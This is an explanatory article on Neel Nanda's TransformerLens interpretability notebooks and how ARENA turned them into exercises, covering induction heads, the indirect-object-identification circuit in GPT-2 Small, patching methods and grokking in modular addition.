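# Neel Nanda's interpretability notebooks and their use in the ARENA curriculum

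## Background and the notebooks that introduce TransformerLens

Neel Nanda's interpretability notebooks are free documents that mix text, runnable Python code and plots. They teach people to examine the inside of transformer language models, the kind of neural network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Many open in Colab, a Google service that runs the code on Google's machines, so a reader needs only a browser. The notebooks introduce mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a trained network computes its outputs. Nanda compared this field, on the podcast AXRP in 2023, to working back from a compiled program to its source code.

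The notebooks use TransformerLens, an open-source Python library that Nanda created in 2022 for reading and editing the values a model computes as it processes text. TransformerLens' *Tutorials* page lists twelve demos. The main one introduces the library's features. Others cover a network that learns modular addition, a model trained on the board game Othello, and a single behaviour of the language model GPT-2 Small.

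Nanda studied at Cambridge and worked with Chris Olah at the AI company Anthropic, trying to reverse-engineer transformers. He left to do independent research, joined DeepMind in 2023, and now leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team. Callum McDougall, who turned several of the notebooks into exercises, works there too, after about six months on Anthropic's interpretability team. McDougall also founded ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, a training programme in London whose exercises are free online. Its seventh run lasted five weeks, from January 5 to February 6, 2026, and one week covered transformers and mechanistic interpretability.

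Much of the ARENA course draws on material that predates ARENA. McDougall and O'Rourke (2023), in *ARENA 2.0*, their report on the second run, trace the curriculum to a deep learning course by Jacob Hilton and to the Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB), which Redwood Research had run. They add that much of the interpretability work in the transformers chapter came from Nanda's open-source material. McDougall (2024), in *How ARENA course material gets made*, similarly says that MLAB's exercises underpin most of the opening chapter, which covers machine learning fundamentals, and that Nanda's notebooks were the basis for several sections on transformers.

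### What a transformer computes

A language model of this kind predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 entries, and "how" with a space before it is a different entry from "how" without one. GPT-2 Small turns each token into a vector of 768 numbers and adds a second vector for the token's position in the text. The sum is the initial value of the residual stream, a running total at each token position to which every later layer adds its output.

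Twelve blocks follow, each made of an attention layer and then an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer. With $x$ for the residual stream entering a block and LN for LayerNorm, a rescaling step, one block computes

$$x_{\text{mid}} = x + \text{Attn}(\text{LN}(x)), \qquad x_{\text{out}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(\text{LN}(x_{\text{mid}})).$$

Only attention moves information between positions. Each attention layer in GPT-2 Small has twelve heads, and each head computes three vectors of 64 numbers at every position: a query, a key and a value. The head compares the query at each position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones to produce weights that add up to one, called the attention pattern. It uses these weights to average the values, then transforms the result and adds it to the residual stream. The MLP layer then processes each position separately, using 3,072 neurons.

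After the last block, a final matrix converts the residual stream into logits, one raw score for each token in the vocabulary. Exponentiating the logits and dividing each result by the sum of the results gives probabilities. The loss, the usual measure of error, is the average of $-\log p$ over the text, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next.

### Why Nanda wrote the library

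The computer holds every number in that account whenever the model runs, but those numbers were hard to access. In the *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*, Nanda writes that after leaving Anthropic he became "extremely frustrated by the state of open source tooling". Good free software existed for using and training models, such as HuggingFace's library and DeepSpeed, but there was very little for examining their internals. Anthropic had an internal tool for that, Garcon, built by Nelson Elhage and Olah, and Nanda credits it as the main inspiration for TransformerLens's core features.

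PyTorch, the framework in which most of these models run, lets a programmer attach a function (a "hook") to a layer and change its inputs or outputs. TransformerLens instead attaches hooks to activations, an idea Nanda copied from Garcon's "ProbePoints". An activation is any single intermediate value, so a researcher can intervene halfway through an attention layer without knowing how its code is arranged.

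Nanda designed TransformerLens to make the gap between having an idea for an experiment and seeing the result as small as possible, so that research would "feel like play". He also wanted people outside the big companies to be able to take part, and in the TransformerLens README he argues that many important open problems need only a small model and a Colab notebook. To that end, he trained a dozen tiny models of one to four layers and put them in the library for practice. Four have no MLP layers, which leaves much less to explain.

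### Building GPT-2 from scratch, and ARENA set 1.1

Nanda chose to have one transformer implementation in TransformerLens cover many slightly different models, so that the same analysis code would work on all of them. This makes the code hard to read, as he admits on the library's *Getting Started* page. He points readers to a separate notebook, the Clean Transformer Demo, which implements only GPT-2, as plainly as possible, with the same internal structure and activation names as TransformerLens.

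Nanda's two-part video tutorial teaches viewers to code GPT-2. The second part comes with tests and a template notebook, in which the reader builds a working GPT-2 by writing the token and position embeddings, LayerNorm, attention, the MLP and the final step to logits. The names match those in TransformerLens, so a student who later uses the library to get a query vector or an attention pattern has already computed the same thing in their own code.

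ARENA's counterpart is exercise set 1.1, "Transformers from Scratch". The TransformerLens README recommends this set for coding GPT-2 and lists Nanda's two videos as its companion. It is less clear whether McDougall built the set directly from Nanda's template. His general acknowledgement covers "several sections" of the chapter without naming them, and the set may also derive from MLAB material. Besides building the model, ARENA's week on the subject covers training transformers and sampling text from them.

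In *New ARENA material*, McDougall (2026) announced a large batch of additional exercises and recommended set 1.1 as a prerequisite for all of them. He also explained that ARENA used to ask students to write their code without an AI assistant because working through things like the exact matrix multiplications in attention gives a mechanical understanding that is hard to get otherwise. By 2026 he had relaxed that advice for much of the material.

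### The main demo: load, cache, hook, ablate

Nanda's main demo begins with a finished model, which is where the template ends. He loads GPT-2 Small with one line of code, then checks that everything works by running the model on a paragraph of the notebook's own text, which gives a loss of about 4.18.

Nanda next introduces caching with the function `run_with_cache`, which runs the model once and returns the logits and every activation computed along the way. His input, a sentence from the abstract of the GPT-2 paper, is 33 tokens long. The cached attention patterns for layer 0 (the library counts from zero) are twelve 33-by-33 grids, one for each head, and an interactive plot shows which earlier tokens each head attends to. Everything above the diagonal is blank because no token can attend to a later one. Storing every activation takes a lot of memory in a larger model, so Nanda also shows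 how to save only the patterns he wants and stop the run after the first layer, then checks that the result is identical.

After observing the model, the reader learns to intervene in its computation with a hook. A hook is an ordinary Python function that receives an activation during the run and may return a replacement for the model to use from then on. Nanda's example is an ablation, the removal of one component to see what changes. His hook receives the value vectors for all twelve heads in layer 0 and sets one head's vectors to zero. That head still computes its attention pattern but no longer moves information between positions.

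Removing head 8 raises the loss on the sentence from 3.999 to 5.453, so the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigns to the correct next tokens falls from about 1.8% to about 0.4%. That is a large effect for one head out of 144. The notebook's text refers to removing head 7, but the code removes head 8.

It is easy to read too much into this number, which comes from one sentence and one head, with no other head for comparison. Setting a value to zero may also give the later layers inputs unlike any seen in training, in which case some of the damage comes from the unusual input rather than from losing the head's contribution. Even a large rise in loss doesn't show what the head does. The example does demonstrate well how few lines of code an intervention takes. Nanda also warns that hooks stay attached to the model until something removes them, so a crash partway through an experiment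 can leave one behind and spoil the next one unnoticed.

The demo next covers activation patching, a more selective intervention that copies an activation from one run into another. It then covers a search that needs no intervention.

### Searching for induction heads

An induction head continues repeated sequences. Nanda's example is a news article about Michael Jordan. Many surnames could follow "Michael", but if "Michael Jordan" has already appeared, the model can find the earlier "Michael" and predict with some confidence that "Jordan" will follow again. The mechanism takes two heads in different layers. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head records at each position which token came just before. In the later layer, the induction head uses that record to find the position just after an earlier copy of the current token, and attends to it. A model with only one attention layer cannot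 do this, because the induction head depends on the previous-token head's output.

To look for such heads in GPT-2 Small, Nanda generates ten sequences of 100 tokens, each made of 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 again. Because the tokens are random, the model can't use grammar or general knowledge to predict them, but it can predict the second half of each sequence by copying from the first. Average loss drops sharply at the halfway point, which shows that some part of the model detects the repetition.

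Which heads are responsible? Take a token at position $i$ in the second half. Its earlier copy is at $i-50$, and the token that followed that copy is at $i-49$. An induction head at position $i$ should therefore attend 49 places back, and Nanda scores each head $h$ by its average attention at exactly that distance:

$$\text{score}(h) = \operatorname{mean}_i \; A_h[i,\, i-49],$$

where $A_h[i,j]$ is the attention that head $h$ pays from position $i$ to position $j$. The code attaches one hook to the attention patterns in all twelve layers. This hook returns nothing, so it reads the patterns and leaves the run unchanged. Head 5 in layer 5 scores extremely highly, and when Nanda plots its pattern on a shorter repeated sequence, the attention falls along a clean diagonal stripe. He then loads DistilGPT-2, a compressed version with half as many layers, and repeats the search on it with the same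 code.

This is better evidence than the ablation, because the definition of an induction head predicts the distance before anyone measures it. But it is evidence only about where a head attends. To show that head 5 in layer 5 causes the drop in loss, one would have to ablate it and check that the loss rises on the second half of the sequence. The demo doesn't do this, although the reader now has the tools to.

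Induction heads are worth finding because they are so common. On AXRP, Nanda said that he and his colleagues first saw them in two-layer models without MLPs, and then found them in every transformer they examined, up to about 13 billion parameters. A stronger hypothesis is that induction heads account for most of a model's ability to learn from its context. The evidence for this is causal in small attention-only models but only correlational in larger ones.

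### From tour to exercises: ARENA set 1.2

Nanda calls the main demo a reference notebook, and near the top he sends newcomers to McDougall's tutorial for a "more structured and gentler introduction to the library". The advice makes sense because every cell in the demo is already complete, so a reader can run it from top to bottom without writing any code or understanding much. The demo is also as comprehensive as a reference work, with lists of available models and a long discussion of LayerNorm.

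The search for induction heads shows the difficulty, because a few short cells contain at least three separate ideas: why random tokens isolate copying, why the relevant distance is 49 and not 50, and how to extract one diagonal from a grid of attention weights. A reader can produce the right plot without being able to explain any of them.

ARENA set 1.2, "Intro to Mech Interp", teaches the foundations of TransformerLens through induction heads, with students writing the code. McDougall explains how he makes exercises using examples from later sets, but his method applies reasonably well to this one. He works through the source material until he understands it, breaks the code into small documented functions, and tries to make each exercise test one idea. He adds hints where he got stuck himself. He wants each section to end with a satisfying result, such as a plot, and not just a passed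 test. The tests still matter because they show students what a function should do and catch mistakes, such as an offset of 50, that can leave a plot looking plausible.

ARENA's exercises give the student less breadth than the demo, which remains the quicker place to look up a function. The library's README lists both as its key tutorials, with ARENA's set first. McDougall treats section 1.1 as a prerequisite for all the exercises he added in 2026, and section 1.2 as very useful groundwork for some of them.

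### TransformerLens in 2026

Nanda no longer maintains the library. Bryce Meyer, a software engineer, ran it for some time, and Jonah Larson took over as primary maintainer in February 2026. *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) announced the current major version on April 17.

Version 3.0 reverses the design decision that had made the old code so hard to read, which was to use a single implementation for every model. Under Nanda's scheme, HookedTransformer, someone had to rewrite each new kind of model to fit that implementation. Support lagged behind the models people wanted to study, and any discrepancy with the original was a possible bug. The replacement, TransformerBridge, leaves HuggingFace's version of a model unchanged and wraps it in an adapter that puts hooks in the standard places. Nanda's demo listed just over 40 models. Version 3.0 launched with support for about 9,000 models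 across 48 architectures, and the README now lists more than 50 architectures. Not all of these models have been checked end to end, but the project publishes a table of those that have.

The old notebooks should still run. Larson kept HookedTransformer working through a compatibility layer, and the main demo's central calls, `run_with_cache` and `run_with_hooks`, work the same way on the bridge. The old activation names also work there. Larson asks users to report as a bug anything that worked in version 2 but fails in version 3.

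A reader who moves the demo's code to the bridge may get different numbers. HookedTransformer simplified a model's weights as it loaded them, folding parts of LayerNorm into neighbouring matrices, and the bridge does not do this by default. In the demo, GPT-2 Small has a bias term after folding that makes "John" about 3.7 times as likely as "Mary", all else being equal. The raw weights contain no such separate term. The ablation figure could also change, because the old processing moved a constant out of the value vectors that the hook sets to zero. According to the TransformerLens migration guide, calling `enable_compatibility_mode()` restores the earlier behaviour.

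The compatibility layer is temporary. TransformerLens' *Model Tables* page carries a warning that the next major version will remove HookedTransformer. The main demo installs the library's newest release, so once that version comes out, someone will have to edit the notebook or pin it to an older release.

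## The exploratory analysis demo and how it became ARENA exercises

In TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, Nanda uses the tools together to find the parts of GPT-2 Small that produce one behaviour, whereas in the main demo he picks a new example to suit each tool. The behaviour is indirect object identification (IOI), the ability to complete "After John and Mary went to the shops, John gave some milk to" with "Mary". The model has to choose the name that appears only once.

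*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) had already traced this behaviour to a circuit of 26 attention heads. Nanda writes at the start that he will "skimp on rigour" and try to "speed run" the search for suggestive evidence of the same circuit. He also admits to "cheating somewhat", since he knows the answer. So the notebook is a good illustration of this kind of research, but it doesn't show whether the same quick methods would find a circuit nobody had mapped.

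### Eight prompts and one number

On a single test prompt, GPT-2 Small gives "Mary" a 70% probability and "John" 4.5%. Nanda then makes eight prompts from four sentences, using each sentence twice and changing only which name is repeated. "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to" should end in "Mary", and the same sentence with "Mary gave" should end in "John". Every name is a single token and every prompt has the same length, so he can average over all eight prompts at any position.

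Nanda's measure is the logit difference, the score of the right name minus the score of the wrong one. Because the two names' probabilities share the same denominator, this equals the logarithm of their ratio. It is unaffected by how likely the model is to continue with "the" or "them" instead of a name. The average over the eight prompts is 3.552, which Nanda rounds to 3.5. A difference of 3.5 makes the right name about $e^{3.5} \approx 33$ times as likely as the wrong one. Wang and colleagues measured 3.56 over 100,000 prompts, so the small sample is close on average, although single prompts range from 1.72 to 5.77.

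The pairing cancels the model's built-in bias towards "John" over "Mary". Call that bias $b$, measured in logits, and let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be the differences the model would show without it. When "Mary" is right the bias counts against the answer, and when "John" is right it counts in favour, so the average over the pair is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(d_1 - b) + (d_2 + b)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}(d_1 + d_2).$$

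Any fixed bias toward one name cancels in the same way, as does a bias toward whichever name came first. This matters most for the prompts about Dan and Sid, where the difference is 1.72 when the answer is "Dan" and 5.28 when it is "Sid". The average of the two, 3.50, is close to the overall figure.

### Guessing before measuring

Before running any experiment, Nanda asks readers to work out how a transformer might do the task, and then gives his own reasoning. Counting names from the final token is hard for attention, because an attention weight of 0.3 on each of two Johns looks the same as a weight of 0.6 on one. Detecting at the second "John" that the token has occurred before should be much easier, and another head could then copy that information to the final token.

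Nanda suggests two ways the model could still avoid predicting "John". It could gather both names at the final token and have an MLP layer delete the repeated one. Or the signal that "John" is repeated could stop a head from attending to "John", so that the head copies only "Mary". MLP layers should contribute most to the final scores if the first explanation is right, and attention heads that attend to "Mary" should contribute most if the second is.

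Nanda warns against two traps here. "Confusion" is gathering data with no hypothesis to organise it, and "dogmatism" is clinging to a wrong hypothesis or avoiding the experiment that might refute it. One of his own guesses is a decent example of why to hold hypotheses loosely. He was "pretty sure" that a model with one attention layer and no MLPs could not do IOI. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2026) trained small models on a symbolic version of the task and found that a single layer was enough. Models trained only on this task have an easier job than GPT-2, but Nanda's argument had seemed to rule out this result.

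The code is deliberately plain and general so that readers can copy it into their own projects. In *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, Nanda offered the notebook as an example of how to start exploring any similar task, and suggested several, such as three-letter acronyms and verb conjugation.

### Working back from the output

Nanda starts at the end of the model, where the numbers have a known meaning. The residual stream at the final token is a sum $r = \sum_i c_i$, with one term $c_i$ for each component that has written to it. If $u_{\text{right}}$ and $u_{\text{wrong}}$ are the directions in the residual stream that the final matrix reads as the two names, then

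$$\text{logit difference} = \frac{r \cdot (u_{\text{right}} - u_{\text{wrong}})}{s} = \sum_i \frac{c_i \cdot (u_{\text{right}} - u_{\text{wrong}})}{s}.$$

Each term in the last sum is one component's direct contribution, which is why the technique is called direct logit attribution. The divisor $s$, the LayerNorm scale, depends on all of $r$, so the split is not strictly linear. Nanda handles this by fixing $s$ at its value from the actual run. As a check, he recomputes the total this way and gets 3.552 again.

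The logit lens uses the same arithmetic but stops the sum partway, showing what the model would answer without the later layers. Until layer 7, the model can't do the task at all. Attention in layer 9 then provides almost all of the gain, and performance falls after that. Since the MLP layers contribute very little, the result favours the guess about blocked attention over the one about deletion.

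Splitting the attention layers into their 144 heads narrows the search much further. Heads L9H6 and L9H9 (layer 9, heads 6 and 9) push strongly towards the right name, while L10H7 and L11H10 push against it. L10H7 alone makes the wrong name about seven times more likely relative to the right one. All four attend from the final token to the correct name, so the first two seem to copy that name and the other two seem to suppress it. Nanda had no explanation for the suppression.

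Direct attribution only covers the last step. A head that told L9H9 where to look, and wrote nothing about names itself, would score zero.

### Activation patching

To find those earlier heads, Nanda runs the model on two prompts that differ in one detail. The clean prompt has "John gave", for example, and the corrupted prompt has "Mary gave". He runs the model on the corrupted prompt, replaces one activation with its value from the clean run, and lets the computation continue. If the answer moves back towards "Mary", that activation carried something that matters. The score is

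$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}},$$

where each term is an average logit difference, always measured against the clean prompt's answer. The corrupted prompts are the same eight with each pair swapped, so the clean value is 3.55 and the corrupted value is exactly −3.55. Suppose a patch brought the difference to 1.775. The score would be $(1.775 + 3.55)/(3.55 + 3.55) = 0.75$. A score of 0 means no change and 1 means full recovery. At 0.5 the logit difference is zero, so a patch that recovers "half" of the performance leaves the model undecided between the two names.

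Nanda first patches the residual stream at every layer and position. In the early layers, only the second "John" matters, as expected, because it is the only token that differs. Around layers 7 and 8, the effect moves to the final token, and the positions in between hardly matter at any layer. So the information that decides the answer stays at the repeated name for more than half of the network before moving to the final token.

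He then patches whole attention and MLP layers. Several attention layers matter, but the MLP layers mostly don't, except for MLP 0. Nanda suspects that MLP 0 acts as an extension of the token embedding and has little to do with IOI, though he calls his evidence only suggestive. Testing one layer at a time may understate the importance of the other MLPs. Wang and colleagues found that removing any single later MLP did little harm, but removing all of them left the model unable to do the task.

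Patching by head gives the parts list. Nanda also patches each head's attention pattern (where it looks) separately from its value vectors (what it would move). His heatmap of the value results is hard to read, but a scatter plot of the same numbers against the results for whole heads makes the groups obvious. He draws the lesson that one should plot "early, often and in diverse ways". The heads fall into three stages:

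| Stage | Main heads | What they attend to | What matters | Name in Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | L3H0 | From the second "John" to the first | Pattern | Duplicate token head |
| Early | L5H5, L6H9 | From the second "John" to the token after the first | Pattern | Induction heads |
| Middle | L7H3, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10 | From the final token to the second "John" | Values | S-inhibition heads |
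| Late | L9H6, L9H9 | From the final token to "Mary" | Pattern (L9H9) | Name movers |
| Late | L10H7, L11H10 | From the final token to "Mary" | Pattern | Negative name movers |

This fits Nanda's earlier guess, but it is odd that L5H5 is involved, because it is the induction head that stood out in the main demo's search with random tokens. Continuing a repeated sequence requires knowing what followed the first "John", while IOI only requires knowing that "John" has occurred before. Nanda's best guess is that the model already had induction heads and they were reused for IOI. If so, circuits in larger models may be harder to interpret, because more of their components will also have other functions.

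### The backup heads

In the notebook's last experiment, Nanda removes L9H9 at the final token. The head contributes 2.99 to the logit difference, so removing it should cut the total from 3.55 to 0.57, but the printed result is 2.92 (the text gives 2.99, apparently a slip). L10H7's contribution becomes much less negative, which adds about 1, and L10H10's becomes more positive by about 0.8. Together, these changes account for roughly three quarters of the gap between the expected and printed results. Nanda checks whether a change in the LayerNorm scale could explain them, finds that it moved by only about 4%, and leaves the explanation to the reader as an exercise.

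Wang and colleagues had seen the same effect on a larger scale. When they removed all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over. A simple ablation can therefore make an important head look almost useless.

In the list of open problems that Nanda published with the walkthrough, one of Wang's co-authors also asked what the negative heads do outside IOI. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), including Nanda, answered this for L10H7 in *Copy Suppression*. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text, the head attends to that earlier appearance and lowers the word's score. After "All's fair in love and", for example, it lowers the score of a second "love", which makes "war" more likely. When the researchers removed everything the head does except this, it kept 76.9% of its effect across ordinary web text.

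That also explains much of the notebook's final puzzle. If L9H9 no longer predicts "Mary", L10H7 has less to suppress. With the three name movers removed, the two negative heads account for 39% of the model's recovery on IOI. The true backup heads work by another mechanism, which the team only partly explained.

### How far the result carries

Nanda compares his findings with the paper's and concludes, fairly, that he found the broad outline. He missed the heads with smaller effects and did not test whether the ones he found can do the task alone. Wang and colleagues tested this for their circuit and found that its 26 heads keep 87% of the model's logit difference when every other head is knocked out. Each of the 26 also contributes measurably. Their circuit is still incomplete, though. A complete circuit should behave like the full model when the same heads are removed from both, but a targeted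 search found sets of heads whose removal opened a gap of up to 3.09 between the two logit differences, almost as large as the full model's original logit difference.

The number of heads also depends on the question. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures how few heads one must swap at the final token to make the model give another prompt's answer more than 90% of the time. GPT-2 Small needs three. Five models with the same architecture and about the same accuracy, which differ from one another only in their random seed, each need two. This doesn't contradict the figure of 26, since the study left the rest of the network running, but it does mean that a map of GPT-2 Small describes only one training run. The study also found that testing such claims on 100 prompts gave the wrong verdict 38% of the time when the true rate was half a percentage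 point below the threshold. Nanda's eight prompts are too few to establish much beyond the large effects in his plots.

A circuit can also fail when the task changes slightly. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) wrote several versions of IOI, for example with three people or in the passive voice, and used an automatic method to find a circuit for each. They compared seven pairs of versions in GPT-2 Small, and in every pair at least one circuit failed on the other version's prompts.

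Researchers at Anthropic built a tool for looking at what an attention head does across a model's whole range of text, not just on a single task such as IOI. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) concluded from their own cases and earlier work that this wider behaviour "rarely matches what a narrow task suggests". One head in Claude Haiku 3.5, which earlier research had described as measuring the width of a line of text, also joins the two halves of years such as 1776 and the pieces of long words. Another, known for choosing answers to multiple-choice questions, seems to have the more general role of finding whatever the model has marked as relevant and helping to repeat it.

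This is a problem for labels like "name mover", though less so for the patching results. Nanda showed that certain heads carry the answer on his prompts, and that stays true whatever else they do. But a reader may take the label to mean that moving names is the head's job. L10H7 is the best check within GPT-2 Small, and there the narrow label turned out to describe a special case of the head's general behaviour. Still, HeadVis rests on a handful of heads from a different and much larger model, so "rarely" is a judgement from experience, not a measured rate. *Localizing Model Behavior With Path Patching* handles this sensibly by treating the dataset as part of the definition of the behaviour.

 

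### Path patching

Nanda points out that activation patching identifies the parts of a circuit but not how they connect. If patching a middle head changes the answer, the head might write to the output itself or might work through a name mover. Wang and colleagues invented path patching to separate the two, and *Localizing Model Behavior With Path Patching* (2023) later gave it a general form. To measure the direct effect of a head $h$ on a receiver $R$:

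1. Run the original prompt and an altered one, and cache every head's output from both. In the altered prompt, three unrelated names replace the original ones, so no name repeats.
2. Run the original prompt again with $h$'s output from the altered run, and hold all other heads at their original values. The change can now reach $R$ only through the residual stream and the MLP layers. Save what $R$ receives.
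3. Run the original prompt once more, give $R$ the saved input, let everything after it compute normally, and measure the logit difference.

Wang and colleagues used this to work backwards from the output. They found the name movers by using the output as the receiver, then the S-inhibition heads by using the name movers' queries, and then the duplicate token and induction heads by using the S-inhibition heads' values.

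Nanda restores a clean activation in a corrupted run, while "Interpretability in the Wild" puts an altered activation into a normal run. Restoring one head shows nothing if two heads must both be right, and damaging one head shows little if another can take over its function. The IOI circuit has many backup heads, so it is useful to try both directions.

### McDougall's three steps

In July 2024, McDougall described how he turns material like this into exercises, using IOI as one of three examples. He starts with something concrete, replicates it until he understands it, and then converts the result. He wanted the IOI exercises to teach what exploratory analysis looks like and to introduce the main ideas behind circuits.

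McDougall worked from Nanda's demo, which already ran and had plots showing what a correct result should look like. He took the rest from the IOI paper. He knew the basics from a talk at the second MLAB bootcamp and had explained IOI to participants at another one in Boston, so most of the replication was new code: several variants of path patching, and a function that combined them to reproduce the paper's chart of how much each head adds to the circuit. He did most of the first pass for each of his three cases in one intense weekend. Whenever something confused him, he wrote himself an explanation in the notebook, and many of these notes later became the text that students read.

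In the last step, he decides what a section should teach by asking what theory and coding techniques he needed for his own replication. He decides where to split the exercises by asking which ideas he had to understand before he could write each piece of code. This assumes that students will struggle where he did, which is plausible for people replicating the same paper.

The method made the most visible difference in path patching. McDougall noticed while coding that the variants were getting complicated, so he looked for the simplest one and made it the first exercise. This variant measures a component's effect on the final value of the residual stream. Only the conversion to logits follows that point, so the third run in the procedure above is unnecessary. Students can therefore learn the central idea of freezing the other heads before dealing with queries, keys and values as receivers.

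McDougall provides his usual hints and opens each section with learning objectives, usually three to six, that tell students what to look out for. He likes sections to end with plots, which are easy to produce for IOI. Examples include the heatmap that shows information jumping to the final token and the chart of the finished circuit.

*The IOI circuit & activation patching*, an unofficial study guide to ARENA set 1.4.1, lists the resulting order: setup, logit attribution, activation patching, path patching, a full replication of the circuit, and a bonus section on the anomalies. The first three follow the demo closely. McDougall added path patching and the replication from the paper. The guide lists those two as optional, so a group that follows it may finish with roughly the same level of evidence as the demo.

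IOI has become a standard teaching case elsewhere too, and Northeastern University's *Week 8* uses it as the main example in a course on circuits. The answer is now easy to look up, which is a drawback for teaching. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces a response in which GPT-5 describes the circuit's main groups of heads and mentions TransformerLens tutorials as a source. A student can get an explanation of the name movers from a chatbot, but will still have to write the patching code to see how strong the evidence for it is.

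## The grokking and Othello notebooks

Any one behaviour in GPT-2 Small is hard to explain completely because the model handles every kind of text. In two other notebooks, Nanda studies transformers that were each trained on a single task. One model adds numbers, and the other predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. A short program can compute the right answer to either task, so researchers can check their explanations against it.

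### A network that generalises late

Researchers at OpenAI found that a small model trained on a task such as modular arithmetic can memorise its training data, fail on held-out examples for a long time, and then suddenly start getting them right. They called this grokking. It is odd because low loss on the training data and high loss on held-out data usually mean that a model has only memorised, and many people would stop training at that point.

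Nanda and Lieberum (2022) offered an explanation of grokking in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*. The accompanying Colab notebook contains the code, interactive plots and most of the technical detail. Lieberum had built a minimal version of the problem and noticed periodic patterns inside the model, and Nanda worked out the algorithm behind them. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) turned the work into a conference paper, *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*.

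The model adds two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and gives the remainder after division by 113. Its input is three tokens, $a$, $b$ and "=", and it gives its answer at the last one. It has one layer with four attention heads and 512 neurons, a residual stream of 128 numbers, and no LayerNorm. There are $113^2 = 12{,}769$ possible inputs. Nanda trained the model on 30% of them for 40,000 epochs (passes through the training data), with strong weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero.

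In the run that ARENA gives students, training loss falls below $10^{-6}$ after just over 1,000 epochs. Test loss hardly moves until shortly before epoch 10,000 and reaches the same level at about 14,000. Memorising takes even less time when measured by accuracy, which is cruder than loss. In 575-lab's *Grokking on modular addition*, an independent rerun, the model passed 99% accuracy on the training pairs at epoch 136.

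Grokking depends on the training settings. Nanda's networks never grokked without weight decay or a similar penalty, and with enough training data the gap between training and test loss disappeared. Nanda and Lieberum also produced grokking in other tasks, such as adding five-digit numbers, but they had to search by hand for an amount of data (700 examples for the addition task) at which the general solution was only slightly simpler than memorising.

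### Finding the waves

The input space is small enough that Nanda could run the model on every possible input. Each activation then has 12,769 values, which fit in a 113 × 113 grid with $a$ along one side and $b$ along the other. In these grids, the attention weights and neuron activations show repeating patterns.

A Fourier transform rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of sine and cosine waves. In the transform of the embedding matrix, which stores one vector for each number, only six of the 56 possible frequencies are at all strong. The rest of the model uses five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A wave of frequency $k$ completes $k$ cycles over 113 steps, so its angle grows by $w = 2\pi k/113$ with each step.

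Sines and cosines are cheap for this model. The embedding is a lookup table with 113 entries, so it can store $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$ as easily as anything else. The attention and MLP layers do the harder part, which is to multiply these values together and combine them:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb),$$
$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb).$$

The output matrices then give each candidate answer $c$ a score made of terms like

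$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc).$$

Take $70 + 50 = 120$, which leaves a remainder of 7. For $c = 7$, $a+b-c$ is 113, and $113w = 2\pi k$ is a whole number of turns, so the cosine is exactly 1 at every frequency. The model never has to carry out the division, because the waves repeat every 113 steps anyway. Any other $c$ stops partway round the circle. Here are the scores for three candidates, giving the five waves equal weight:

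| Candidate $c$ | $k=14$ | $k=35$ | $k=41$ | $k=42$ | $k=52$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 8 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 15 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

The last row shows why one wave isn't enough. At frequency 14, the wrong answer 15 scores 0.998, almost the same as the correct answer 7, and only the other frequencies separate them.

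### How well the explanation holds

Nanda and colleagues replaced the model's logits with a weighted sum of these five cosines. The sum explains 95% of the variance in the logits and lowers the test loss from $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$ to $4.7 \times 10^{-8}$. Removing any one of the key frequencies raises the loss considerably, while removing all the others cuts it by 70%. An ablation that removes most of the possible components and improves the model is much stronger evidence than one that only makes the model worse.

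They also found ten directions in the neurons' output that the final matrices use, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Deleting those ten raises the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 that guessing evenly among the 113 answers would give.

The account is incomplete. A single frequency explains more than 85% of the variance in 433 of the 512 neurons, but the other 79 fit less well, and the MLP layer multiplies two waves only approximately. Still, no account of a circuit for a behaviour of GPT-2 Small is nearly as detailed.

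### Measuring the hidden change

Once Nanda knew which waves mattered, he could use two measures to find when saved copies of the model began to use them. Restricted loss keeps only the logits' $\cos(w(a+b))$ and $\sin(w(a+b))$ terms at the five key frequencies, plus a constant. It measures how well the general algorithm performs on its own. Excluded loss, which he computed on the training pairs, removes the key frequencies and keeps everything else. A memorised answer is spread thinly over all the waves, so removing a few has little effect on a model that has only memorised.

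Until about epoch 1,400, training loss and excluded loss fall together because the model is memorising. From then until about epoch 9,400, training and test loss are flat, but excluded loss rises because the model increasingly uses the waves to answer pairs it had already memorised. Restricted loss also starts to fall during this period. Test loss drops only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, as weight decay removes the remaining memorised answers, which had been masking the general algorithm already in place.

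This is good evidence against the network drifting at random until it happens on a solution. It doesn't let anyone predict grokking, though, because both measures require the five key frequencies, which Nanda got from the finished model. The paper acknowledges that it has no general way to predict when the drop will come.

### Later work on modular arithmetic

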